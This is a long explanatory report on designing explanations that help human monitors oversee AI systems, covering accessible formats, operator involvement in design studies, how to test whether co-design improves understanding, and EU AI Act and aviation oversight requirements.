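The simplest way to adapt a picture for a screen reader is to describe it in text. The experts who reviewed the traffic prototype recommended this above all. But a description can leave out the information the picture conveys. The text that accompanied the simplified LIME chart explained that a higher bar meant more influence but didn't name the factors or give their values, so it would help only someone who could see the bars. A better description would name the factors in order of importance.

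Even a good description of a picture loses some information about the shape and position of objects, and the reader depends on someone else's choice of details. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI describes the whole scene when they want to know about one object. Choudhury writes that blind people may be able to check some parts of a description by touch, hearing or smell, but not others, such as colour. A description could mark the parts that the monitor cannot check independently.

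Sound can convey a pattern more directly than a list of numbers. The detailed SHAP chart in the traffic prototype has a sound for each data point, and users move through the points with the keyboard. A rising pitch could convey a trend, but it would be less precise than numbers and would vanish once played. In a control room, it would also compete with alarms and the screen reader's speech. Deaf monitors would need the same information in another form. Text usually works well for them because reading is much faster than listening.

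Screen readers also need a clear page structure, with headings, labelled buttons and a sensible reading order. People who use them receive information one piece at a time, so they lose the quick comparisons that a visual layout allows. The three people who tried the traffic prototype found tables hard to picture even when the screen reader announced the row headers, and preferred paragraphs or short points.

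Displays that update themselves are harder still. *The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers* (2025) warns that rapidly changing AI suggestions may cause the same problems as web pages that refresh automatically. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) describes an earlier study in which coding assistants overwhelmed visually impaired developers with suggestions and made them switch context too often. A live trace of an agent's actions could do the same. The designer could hold back routine updates until the monitor asks for them, but urgent warnings should still interrupt so that the monitor doesn't learn of a problem too late.

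Monitors may also need an explanation in another language. A translated explanation can fail to match the controls, for instance if it gives a button's name in Spanish but the button is labeled in English. Kodandaram and colleagues expect such mismatches to affect agents too, but their study was entirely in English.

### Does plain wording make an explanation less true?

Plain wording helps people without technical training and some people with cognitive disabilities. A designer can change how an explanation is worded without changing its content. A common objection to simplifying is that it makes an explanation less true. This can happen, and it can reduce trust. Kulesza's music listeners gave their lowest trust ratings to the least sound explanations.

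Tielman and colleagues make this distinction in their classification of explanations. They list the level of language, from technical to easy-to-read, separately from what the explanation is about. But their example changes both. In the technical version, a program predicts an 89% probability of a heart attack because the patient's chest pain is of the "asymptomatic" type and a segment of the heart tracing slopes upwards. In the plain version, the risk is high because the patient has high blood pressure.

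Replacing "89%" with "high" makes the explanation less complete. Giving a different cause is worse, because it makes the explanation unsound if the program did not rely on blood pressure. Tielman and colleagues present the two versions as different types of explanation for different people, so the change may be deliberate. But plain language did not require either change. The explanation could have been: "The program puts this patient's risk of a heart attack at 89 in 100 because the patient has no chest pain and one part of the heart tracing slopes upwards."

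This rewording keeps the content but may not make it easy to understand. Many people would not know why having no chest pain should raise the risk, and explaining this would make the text longer. For experts, a technical term can be clearest. A radiologist understands "subdural" immediately, and "near the skull" is less precise. The wording should suit the people who do the job rather than a general reader.

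Some people also need less content, even when the words are plain. Someone with a poor working memory may be unable to keep four reasons in mind while deciding what to do, so the designer has to leave out the minor ones. The explanation is then less complete, but it can still be sound.

It is not yet clear whether wording or content matters more. The people who preferred the simplified explanations in the traffic prototype were comparing versions that differed in both. To separate the two, researchers could write a short and a long explanation, each in technical and plain language, and count the system's errors that monitors catch with each of the four versions.

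## How operators are involved in design, and what they ask for

To compare explanations, designers need some idea of what monitors want to know. Nguyen and Zhu (2022), in *Towards Better User Requirements*, found that only a small share of research on explainable AI included asking people about this before building a system. Many projects involved users only to evaluate what the researchers had already designed.

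Operators can take part earlier, and in several ways. The table runs from the least influence over the design to the most.

| Degree of involvement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Designers observe operators at work | Habits and shortcuts that operators would not think to mention | What operators would want from a system that does not exist yet |
| Designers interview operators | Reasons, worries and past failures | Needs that people can't put into words |
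| Operators test prototypes | Questions that occur to people only when they see an output | Needs outside the prototype's basic design |
| Operators help to design the interface (co-design) | Priorities, including what to leave out | Whether the design works |
| Operators keep a say after deployment | Problems that develop over weeks, such as boredom | Basic mistakes, until they are expensive to fix |

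Projects often combine these methods. *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing in Underground Room-and-Pillar Coal Mines* (2026) describes a system that recommends routes for vehicles that carry coal inside a mine. Its developers interviewed miners and vehicle operators, checked the mine layout and interface in design sessions, and then ran two usability tests with six people. As a result, they added audible alerts and switched to a more interpretable AI model.

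### Observation and interviews

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, watched air traffic controllers in two UK operations rooms and held discussions with 12 of them. The controllers use software that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. One said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged "were never conflicts", so controllers had to learn which warnings to ignore. Another found a tool right about 90% of the time and took extra care in situations where it had been wrong before.

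Controllers learn about these weak spots from experience and from colleagues on the same shift, and shift teams vary in how they use the same tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, add that controllers compare one tool with another when in doubt and are trained never to rely on tools alone. Designers might therefore show where a tool tends to fail and let controllers share examples, as well as explaining each warning.

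Interviews can cover more systems and more kinds of work. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems; the interviews averaged 23 minutes. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Some did not care how a system worked, or were content to trust its developers.

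Many did want to know how a system fails, and asked to see edge cases, where it reaches its limits. One complained that companies promoted their AI but "no one wanted to talk about the warts". At least 11 of the 18 wanted to know about the data, for example whether the training data matched the situation in which they would use the system. Several preferred to "poke around" by changing the inputs and watching what happened, and many contacted developers or other users when the official explanation was too shallow or too technical.

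People who turn down an explanation may still want to understand the system but prefer to investigate it themselves or ask someone they trust.

The interviews are only indirect evidence about monitors. Just four interviewees described themselves as end users, and all four had other main jobs at the time. Interviewees also spoke more often about other people's needs than about their own. The paper's counts don't always match its lists of participants, so the exact proportions matter less than the range of answers.

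### Learning from prototypes

Interviews work less well when people have never used anything like the system. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked hospital clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups.

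The developers then showed the clinicians a prediction with no explanation, hoping this would prompt questions. For the first infant, the software estimated a risk of 1%, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked anything. For the second, it again estimated 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, Hanne, asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

To learn how clinicians reach a judgment, the developers spent three days watching them work. One clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video and two colleagues did not. She replayed a ten-second clip and pointed until they agreed, but none of them put into words what they were seeing. This gave the developers the idea of a graph showing the estimated risk for every five seconds of video. For the third infant, the graph led the clinicians to the last 30 seconds, where they noticed a clenched fist, which they knew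 is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

The team had expected to need technical methods such as SHAP. The graph shows clinicians where to find evidence they can judge for themselves, but it gives no reasons.

Sporsem and colleagues contrast their experience with a 2025 study by Obaidi and colleagues, which found that interviews were more efficient than focus groups or surveys for learning what explanations people need. That study did not test observation, so the two findings are compatible. Hoffman's interviewees also had experience with AI, while the clinicians had almost none.

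Whether the graph helps clinicians catch errors is less clear. The clinicians seriously disagreed with the software only once, over an infant whose risk it put at 76% and they considered low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" The clinicians watched the video again and reassessed the infant. They still saw no clear signs but decided to monitor the child more closely. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old, and the study does not establish whether the software or the clinicians were right. Sporsem and colleagues also warn that clinicians may wrongly assume that the software reasons as they do. For instance, the clenched fist may not be what raised its estimate.

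Air traffic controllers have also tested prototypes. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two AI agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and chooses one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, plans the routes of many aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, both displays marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant, and Falcon's display also showed the agent's plans.

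The markings helped the controllers find a fault in Hawk. It had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, the gap closes by one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controllers thought Hawk was too cautious. However, the markings did not help them understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation.

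The experts appreciated Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret". Falcon is a more complex agent and also has a fuller display, so the display may not be the only reason for this. These findings are preliminary, but they show what experts can contribute at this stage. A developer without their training might not have realised that a 12-knot difference was unimportant.

### Co-design: four groups and an AI grader

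In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Cedric Faas and four co-authors describe workshops in which people first tried an oversight job and then designed an interface for it. The 12 participants worked in groups of three, with two groups from computer science and two from psychology. All had experience of grading in their subject, but not with AI. Each group met for two sessions of two hours.

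Participants had to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They received a model solution and two exercises with 41 answers each, along with the points the AI had given. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the grades.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and afterwards discussed ways to check only some of the answers. One idea was to look for undeserved points, especially in unusual answers and those with full marks or none. Another was to look for students the AI had wrongly failed. Some suggested checking whatever was easiest or most fun.

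Monitors who look only for undeserved points will miss students whom the AI graded too harshly, and those who focus on protecting students from failing will miss the undeserved points. The choice of strategy also affected how people felt. One participant who took points away felt bad about harming students, while another in the same group, who tried to save students from failing, found the work more satisfying. Unless an employer says which errors matter most, monitors may choose the strategy that feels best.

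After discussing the experience, the groups drew their ideal interfaces on paper. The researchers identified four requirements in what they said and drew.

| Requirement | Features that groups added | Features that groups left out |
|---|---|---|
| Understand one's role | Reminders to take a break or finish; a single button to end the whole task | An accept-or-reject button for each answer (two groups) |
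| Understand the AI | Confidence scores; highlighting of the decisive parts of an answer; the AI's general grading policy | |
| Contribute something meaningful | A list of borderline cases; encouraging comments for students; progress bars | A progress bar (one group added it, then removed it) |
| Have contact with others | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers; a chatbot with a human name; a penguin that danced at good answers | |

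The most surprising choice is to leave out an accept-or-reject button, which seems like a basic control for a monitor. A button beside every answer suggests that the monitor should judge every answer, which participants had wrongly tried to do. One group also separated finding errors from fixing them. Some participants noticed that being able to change a grade tempted them to take over the grading, and one group proposed asking the AI to regrade an answer instead.

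This solution gives monitors less causal power than letting them correct a grade would. They can only ask for another attempt, and the AI may repeat its mistake. Without an accept button, the employer also lacks a simple record of which answers someone has checked. Leaving out the button makes sense for grading, where monitors check a sample and can correct errors later, but not for jobs in which each output needs approval before it takes effect.

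Participants also wanted contact with the AI, which they imagined as a colleague with whom they could discuss grades and share responsibility. This request is riskier because, the researchers caution, a human-like system may encourage bias and overreliance.

The workshops show what people want after 20 minutes of an unfamiliar job. Nobody built the paper interfaces or tested whether they helped people find more grading errors. The participants also didn't do the job long enough for the novelty to wear off.

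### Three months with eight tutors

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied a real oversight job over a university term. The tutors of a statistics course had to check how an AI learning assistant talked to the course's 159 students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of these comments before letting them influence the assistant, so the comments had no effect on it for the first two months.

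The researchers attended weekly meetings, gave the tutors four questionnaires and held workshops after six and twelve weeks. At the first workshop, the tutors described the work as repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. They were mostly satisfied with their freedom and could manage the workload, but one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes.

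| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Among the most valued, because tutors could pick more interesting ones |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Among the most valued, because it created a sense of community |
| An inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but they wanted comments more often |
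| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Gave the work more purpose, but happened only once |
| Messages to students | Allowed more direct help, but students could not reply |
| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |

Seven of the eight tutors then gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood the job and how they were doing. However, all but one rated the work as sociable as before or less so, even though they liked the sharing page. The researchers suggest that the page made the tutors notice how little social contact the job provided.

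With eight tutors, no comparison group and six changes made at once, we can't tell which change affected which rating. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, at a busy time of term. The study examined their experience of the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. The filter could make them miss mistakes if they skip dull conversations that contain them.

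A better interface could not solve every problem. The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, because the assistant did not regularly change in response. An interface can show monitors the effects of their interventions only if there are any. The most relevant of the six changes, the new instructions, was to the assistant rather than the interface.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. They disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed their own inconsistency, seeing a problem in one chat "and then in another chat I see it as the opposite". Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where tutors disagree, but someone responsible for the assistant must decide what the standard is. A standard is also necessary for measurement, since nobody can calculate a hit rate without agreeing on what counts as an error.

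Following the tutors for a whole term revealed things that a single workshop would have missed. The tutors asked for more contact with students only after they had tried sharing conversations with one another. They also used features in unplanned ways. For example, one tutor used messages meant for students to tell the AI about its mistakes, which suggests that the ordinary feedback form was not precise enough.

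For operators to have a say after deployment, they therefore need the power to get things changed. Otherwise, they will keep reporting the same problems and may eventually give up.

### Sorting the requests

Many of the operators' requests fit the three requirements.

| Requirement | What operators asked for |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Where the system is unreliable, how confident it is, what data it learned from, and which evidence affected this output |
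| Interactivity | Ways to choose which cases to check, replay the evidence, try different inputs, and ask the system to reconsider |
| Accessibility | Displays they can read quickly, alerts they can hear, and explanations that are neither too shallow nor too technical |

People in the same profession can want different things. Clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said a difficult diagnosis calls for more explanation than deciding which bed to use, and two said experience matters. One senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. In a Japanese project, *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, five cardiologists favoured comparisons with other patients and explanations based on established medical principles. They rejected designs that showed only part of a graph.

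In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians found explanations of individual cases helpful but said the charts could be confusing and take too long to read in a busy clinic, especially when several features had combined to produce a diagnosis. None of the requests described here concerned a disability. Designers who want to learn about barriers related to disability need to recruit people who face them.

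Operators' requests can suggest which features to test, but they don't show that those features work. For example, the graders wanted confidence scores, but these did not improve decisions overall in the 2024 vehicle experiment. The clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* found that explanations increased their trust particularly when the explanations matched what they already knew, which could be a problem when the clinician and the AI are both wrong. Separate experiments are needed to test whether involving operators in design leads to explanations that they understand better.

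Operators also made requests that fit none of the three requirements. They wanted to know what their job was, to do something worthwhile, to talk to colleagues and to see that their interventions made a difference. Hoffman's interviewees wanted access to developers they trusted. These requests mostly concern how the work is organised, but they also affect oversight, because a monitor who thinks the work is pointless may stop trying to do it well.

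An employer can meet some of these needs without changing the explanations. The tutors' employer, for example, could have given them a written standard for the assistant's behaviour and a regular report on what happened to their comments.

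## Whether involving operators improves their understanding

People who recommend co-design often assume that it produces explanations that operators understand better. To test this, researchers would need to compare how well operators understand a system when its explanations were designed with operators' help and when the same designers spent the same time and money without it. The workshops described above can't settle the question, because nobody built a comparison display without the operators' help.

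Involving operators in design could improve their understanding in two ways. Operators may help designers produce a better explanation, which benefits everyone who later holds the job (the design route). Or they may learn about the system by taking part, which does nothing for their successors (the learning route). An employer who confuses the two may pay for workshops hoping for a better display and get only a few well-informed operators, who may then leave.

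### What each route requires

The design route works only if:

1. Operators know something relevant that the designers don't.
2. The designers can find it out from them.
3. The designers are free to change the explanation in response.
4. The change improves understanding, and not only satisfaction.
5. What helps the participants also helps other operators.

The Norwegian team behind the cerebral palsy software changed its design after watching clinicians work, adding a graph. It is unknown whether the graph improved anyone's understanding of the software.

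An explanation that faithfully reflects how operators think can still reduce their understanding. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) proposes a method for translating a classifier's output into terms that match how users already reason, such as their rules of thumb for spotting a fake review. Such an explanation would be easy to follow, but if the classifier relies on something else, the explanation is unsound, and people who believe it will mispredict what the classifier will do. The paper calls for tests of whether explanations achieve their goals in real use. It also allows designers to take users' beliefs from earlier research, so they can learn some of what operators think without involving any operators.

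Learning through participation requires less from the designers. It works only if participants receive accurate information about the system, remember it, and still have the job when the system is in use. The system also has to keep working the way they learned, and retraining may change that. Participants may learn little about a real system's errors from a workshop where they only sketch interfaces on paper.

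In the internet radio experiment, listeners who had the longer tutorial still understood the radio better days later, so operators could plausibly learn about a system by helping to design it. But the listeners did not help design anything. If a design workshop helps because someone explains the system, a short course could do the same for the whole workforce.

### Reasons to doubt that involvement helps

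People who help design explanations may ask for ones they like rather than ones they learn from. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations for Similarity-Based Recommendations*, Tsai and Brusilovsky (2019) used a participatory process to design explanations for a recommender system. They used card sorting and interviews with 15 people to identify the interfaces users preferred, then measured performance with six interfaces in a study of 18 people. The results suggested that the preferred interface might not perform as well as others.

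In *Designing for Understanding* (2026), an experiment on privacy notices, people were more satisfied and felt more in control with a layout that divided the notice into tabs than with plain text. But the layout had no significant effect on their answers to questions about the content, which were right 63% of the time on average. People who spent longer looking at the text tended to score higher. Neither study compared involvement with no involvement, but both show why a design team shouldn't treat users' preferences as evidence of understanding. The RoboLeader ratings suggested the same, and the agent display that participants helped to refine did not significantly raise accuracy.

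Another objection is that operators who volunteer may be unusually able or interested. They might have understood the system well anyway, so taking part can seem to teach them more than it does. Their input can also make the design worse for others, as when an experienced radiologist removes a definition that a new colleague needs.

Operators who spend several hours with the designers learn a good deal about the system and may no longer notice what would confuse a newcomer. Their approval of the final display is then poor evidence that it explains the system to anyone else.

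A small group of participants may also not represent the workforce. If 4% of operators have a colour vision deficiency, a random group of six has a 22% chance of including at least one of them. The problem is worse when researchers recruit people who don't do the job. Nguyen and Zhu point out that many studies of explainable AI use workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who do not represent any particular job or context of use.

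Involvement can also be associated with a worse project. In *Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects*, Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues followed 29 commercial software projects. Those with a user representative on the team tended to have more difficulties with both the process and the product. This doesn't show that the representatives caused the difficulties, since companies may be more likely to appoint one when a project is already hard, but it is a reason not to assume that involvement can only improve a design.

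### How often researchers test understanding

Few studies of explainable AI both involve users early and measure what they understand, so most of the research can't show whether involvement improves understanding. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveyed 53 papers published up to May 2022, all of which included some kind of user study.

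| What the researchers did | Share of the 53 papers |
|---|---|
| Involved people in evaluating the system | 84.9% |
| Involved people in the early analysis of needs and context | 28.3% |
| Did both | 17.0% |
| Measured qualities of the system, such as effectiveness, trust or satisfaction | 60.4% |
| Measured users' understanding or learning | 35.8% |

Nine papers therefore involved people both early on and in the evaluation. According to the survey's classification, only one of them measured understanding. In that study, which involved lawyers, the researchers collected requirements and evaluated the prototype at the same time, so the requirements can't have shaped the prototype they tested.

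The 35.8% may also overstate how often researchers use questions with right answers. Mangold and colleagues found that researchers who measure "understandability" usually mean how easy a system feels to understand. In the studies they reviewed, researchers measured this with questionnaires in every case but one, where they used an interview. Only five of the 18 questionnaires were validated. Some researchers did ask people to explain how the system worked, which is closer to a test. But the feeling of understanding is an especially poor measure for co-design, because people may feel they understand a display just because they helped make it.

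### The closest case: a fitness app

No published experiment on AI explanations appears to compare how well operators understand displays designed with and without their involvement. *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest case, a commercial fitness app called Freeletics Bodyweight Coach that uses AI to choose each user's workouts. Some users imagined that human coaches were choosing the workouts. When the app scheduled lighter workouts for recovery, some users did two or three days' training in one session and risked injury.

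Over six months, a team of researchers and company employees worked through five stages:

1. The app's developers described how it chose workouts, and the team listed the main factors.
2. The team interviewed 14 users about how they thought the app worked. Most suspected that age, sex and past workout times mattered. None knew that the app used six months of workout times to place them in a performance class, or that their plan followed a twelve-week cycle.
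3. Eleven people, including some who had never used the app, sorted 19 cards with possible explanations according to what would interest them and help them to understand a recommendation.
4. The team and other employees designed two prototypes that explained the chosen factors.
5. Sixteen users each tried one prototype and answered questions such as "What influence do better or worse workout times have?" The team compared their replies with model answers.

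All 16 users gave correct or mostly correct answers about workout times, 15 did so about training cycles, and 14 about performance classes. They understood much more than the 14 interviewees had, but this was not a controlled comparison. The users had just explored the prototype, so the test does not show what they would remember later.

Eiband and colleagues advise against testing a prototype on the people who sorted the cards, because the cards have already exposed them to explanations. Testing on other people prevents what the sorters learned by taking part from affecting the results. The fitness app is therefore evidence that explanations from a partly participatory process can work for people who did not choose their content.

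The study doesn't show that involving users improved the explanations, because nobody tested a prototype designed without users. Any clear account of the twelve-week cycle might have worked as well. The card sorting ranked four subjects highest: performance classes, training cycles, workout times and whether the training focused on strength or cardio. Before speaking to any users, the team had identified performance classes and training cycles as the factors that most influenced the workouts. Explaining performance classes would have meant mentioning workout times too, so a design without users might have covered much the same subjects.

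### Randomised trials in health care

Health care has better comparisons, where patients sometimes help to write the information that other patients receive. *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* (Wiles, Kay and colleagues, 2022) covers 23 randomised trials of involving patients or the public, three of which concern understanding.

Two of the review's trials concern how materials are designed. In one, Chumbley and colleagues gave 100 surgical patients a leaflet about a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. Some got a leaflet the researchers had written after consulting patients, and others got one written without consultation. Patients with the first leaflet found the information clearer and knew more about the pump, but were just as worried about using it. The review raises doubts about how well the trial guarded against bias.

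Guarino and colleagues ran a larger trial with 1,092 military veterans at ten medical centres. They compared a consent form that potential participants had helped develop with one written by the investigators alone. The two groups did not differ in overall understanding or in satisfaction. This result is less conclusive than it would normally be with so many veterans, because the researchers assigned whole medical centres to one form or the other and so had only ten units to compare. Wiles and colleagues also describe the measure as self-reported understanding, which might miss a real difference in what people knew.

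Taking part in a discussion can teach people more than reading does. In a trial of 1,774 members of the public by Carman and colleagues, those who discussed the use of medical evidence in decisions about care, whether in person or online, gained more knowledge than a control group that received only reading material. But the participants were discussing policy, not designing an explanation, so operators who spend an afternoon helping to design a screen layout may not learn as much.

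These trials show that both routes are possible, but they give no reliable estimate of how large either effect would be in AI monitoring, where understanding means predicting a system's behaviour rather than recalling facts from a leaflet. Studies of involvement can also easily leave the question open. Wiles and colleagues excluded 64 studies because their designs could not separate the effect of involvement from other effects.

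### User participation in other software

Research on ordinary software covers many more projects but rarely measures understanding separately. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (Jun He and William King, 2008) combined the results of 82 studies and found that user participation had a small to moderate benefit, with stronger effects on users' attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. This is consistent with people coming to like and accept a system partly because they had a say in it.

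He and King recommend that a company make potential users feel involved if it wants them to accept a system, and use participation to teach developers what they don't know about the work if it wants productivity. The advice about productivity fits the design route, and it suggests that a project can make operators feel involved without learning much from them.

The experiment in *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness* (1997) should not count as evidence unless someone else replicates it. Hunton and Price reported that they had randomly assigned 144 data entry clerks to different degrees of influence over the design of a payroll screen, and that the clerks' performance rose with their influence. A university investigation later concluded that Hunton had fabricated data in two other papers, and journals retracted about 30 of Hunton's papers, according to Retraction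 Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). Even if the payroll result is genuine, it concerns how well the clerks worked, not what they understood.

### A test that would separate the two routes

Researchers could separate the routes by giving three groups the same test of understanding. The scores here are invented.

| Group | Display | Average score (of 100) |
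|---|---|---|
| Operators who took part in the design | Co-designed | 80 |
| Newcomers | Co-designed | 70 |
| Newcomers | Designed without operators | 65 |

The display's design accounts for 5 points, because the newcomers differ only in which display they use. Taking part in the design process accounts for another 10, because the people with the co-designed display differ only in whether they took part. If researchers compared only the participants with the newcomers on the other display, they would find a difference of 15 points and might attribute all of it to the better design.

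How much each route contributes depends on the size of the workforce. If six of 40 operators take part, the average score across all 40 rises by 6.5 points, of which 5 come from the design and 1.5 from the six people who learned more. Once those six leave, only the 5 points from the design remain. In a team of eight where everyone takes part, the average rises by the full 15 points.

This arithmetic is valid only if the groups are otherwise alike. If the participants were volunteers so able that they would have scored 76 with the co-designed display even without helping to design it, taking part would account for only 4 points. To prevent this, researchers could recruit more volunteers than they need, choose the participants from them at random, and use the rest as the newcomers.

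Participants will also have spent more time with the system. Participation includes that extra time, so the researchers shouldn't control for it in the main comparison. But they could add a group of newcomers who get an equally long training course. If those newcomers also scored 80, the employer could get the benefit of the learning route from a course, without involving operators in the design.

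Participants may understand a display particularly well because they shaped it to suit themselves. To test this, the researchers could give some participants the display designed without operators. If those participants scored 72, taking part would add 7 points with that display, compared with 10 with their own. The extra 3 points would depend on participants using the display they had helped to make.

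The test must not favour the participants, so someone outside the design team should write the questions, using cases that did not come up in the workshops. The researchers could repeat the test some months later to see how much of the learning lasts.

A 5-point difference is realistic but hard to detect. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019), people answered 63.2% of comprehension questions about an algorithm correctly with a basic display and 74.7% with a text display. That change of format made a difference of 11.5 points, so operators' suggestions could easily make a smaller one. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the researchers would need about 140 newcomers with each display for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, but fewer than 40 people per group to detect the 10-point difference from taking part.

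One design team may also be better than another, and adding more people to the study would not solve that problem. With a single display of each kind, the researchers would learn which display was better, but not whether involving operators was the reason. Suppose that the average scores of displays made by the same method have a standard deviation of 5 points. The researchers would then need about 17 teams working with operators and 17 working without them, even if they measured each display's average score perfectly. Using student design teams might make this affordable, but their displays might not resemble professional ones.

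An employer that has both a co-designed display and an older one can randomly assign new trainees to one or the other and compare their scores. This would show which display its future operators understand better, whatever the reason, so the employer could choose between them without knowing whether involving operators improves understanding in general.

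## What laws and standards require of explanations for monitors

The main rules on explanations for monitors are the European Union's AI Act, guidance from the EU's aviation regulator, and voluntary documents from standards bodies. They share the broad principle that a monitor should be able to understand an AI system and intervene in it, but none sets a minimum level of understanding. The aviation guidance comes closest to a usable specification. Employers that test whether their operators understand an AI system usually do so by choice.

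### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that grade students or sort job applicants. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Monitors usually work for the deployer, so the company that designs an explanation often doesn't employ the people who rely on it.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires | What it leaves open |
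|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, with instructions for use | Whether each output needs an explanation, and how detailed it should be |
| 14 | Provider, partly through measures that the deployer carries out | Overseers who are able to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | How well they must understand it |
| 16 | Provider | Compliance with the accessibility requirements of two EU directives | How to adapt an explanation |
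| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | How much training is enough |

Article 13 is mostly about the instructions that come with a system. They must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, and the oversight measures. Only "where applicable" must they also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs. If the hospital program often mistakes movement for bleeding, its maker would have to disclose this in the instructions. Article 13 does not require a warning beside the alarm, where a radiologist would be more likely to see it.

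Article 14 concerns the overseers themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, the provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
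- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt.

The first three items concern what overseers know, and the last two concern what they can do. The article therefore covers some conditions for effective oversight but requires little interactivity beyond intervention. An overseer who can reject any output and has a working stop button has the controls the article lists, even if they can't ask the system questions or correct the model.

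The item on automation bias requires only that people be aware of the bias. People can know that they tend to trust a system too much and still do it, and a reminder to check carefully did not help in the experiment described earlier. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. For example, a provider could put a warning in the training material while the deployer sets a productivity target that leaves no time to heed it.

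The one numerical rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 16% get past both. But if the same display misleads both people, up to 40% could still get through. The rule does not specify how well they must understand what they are checking.

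### Accessibility and training under the Act

Article 16 refers to two directives, one on the websites and mobile apps of public bodies and one on certain consumer products and services, such as smartphones, ticket machines and online banking. A private company's control-room display fits neither description well, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether Article 16 extends the directives' requirements to it. Employers have a separate duty under EU equality law to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers, but they usually do this for one worker at a time and may do it only after the system has been designed.

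Where the requirements apply, they are useful but general. The directive on public bodies requires content to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which in practice means features such as text alternatives for images and controls that work from a keyboard. A heat map would need a text description, but one as incomplete as the traffic prototype's could pass a superficial check and still give a blind monitor almost no information.

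Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes the deployer responsible for choosing and training overseers. It also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so poor instructions can weaken oversight even when the deployer is conscientious. The Act does not set a test of competence, so a certificate of attendance might be the only evidence of what an overseer has learned.

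None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems such as exam graders, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include all four articles in the table.

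The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components under EU product safety laws, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The AI grader from the design workshops would fall under the earlier date, and the hospital program probably under the later one, because such software is usually a medical device. The amendments changed when Article 14 applies but not its wording.

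### Aviation: the closest thing to a specification

The AI Act affects aviation indirectly. Article 108 requires the EU to take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. That range includes the articles on instructions and oversight, but not the accessibility and training duties in Articles 16 and 26.

The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024, gives non-binding guidance to companies that want approval for a system. It classifies systems by how much authority the human user keeps. Systems that recommend a diversion airport need special explanations, as do systems that act by themselves while the pilot can still intervene, but systems that only help a pilot notice other aircraft do not.

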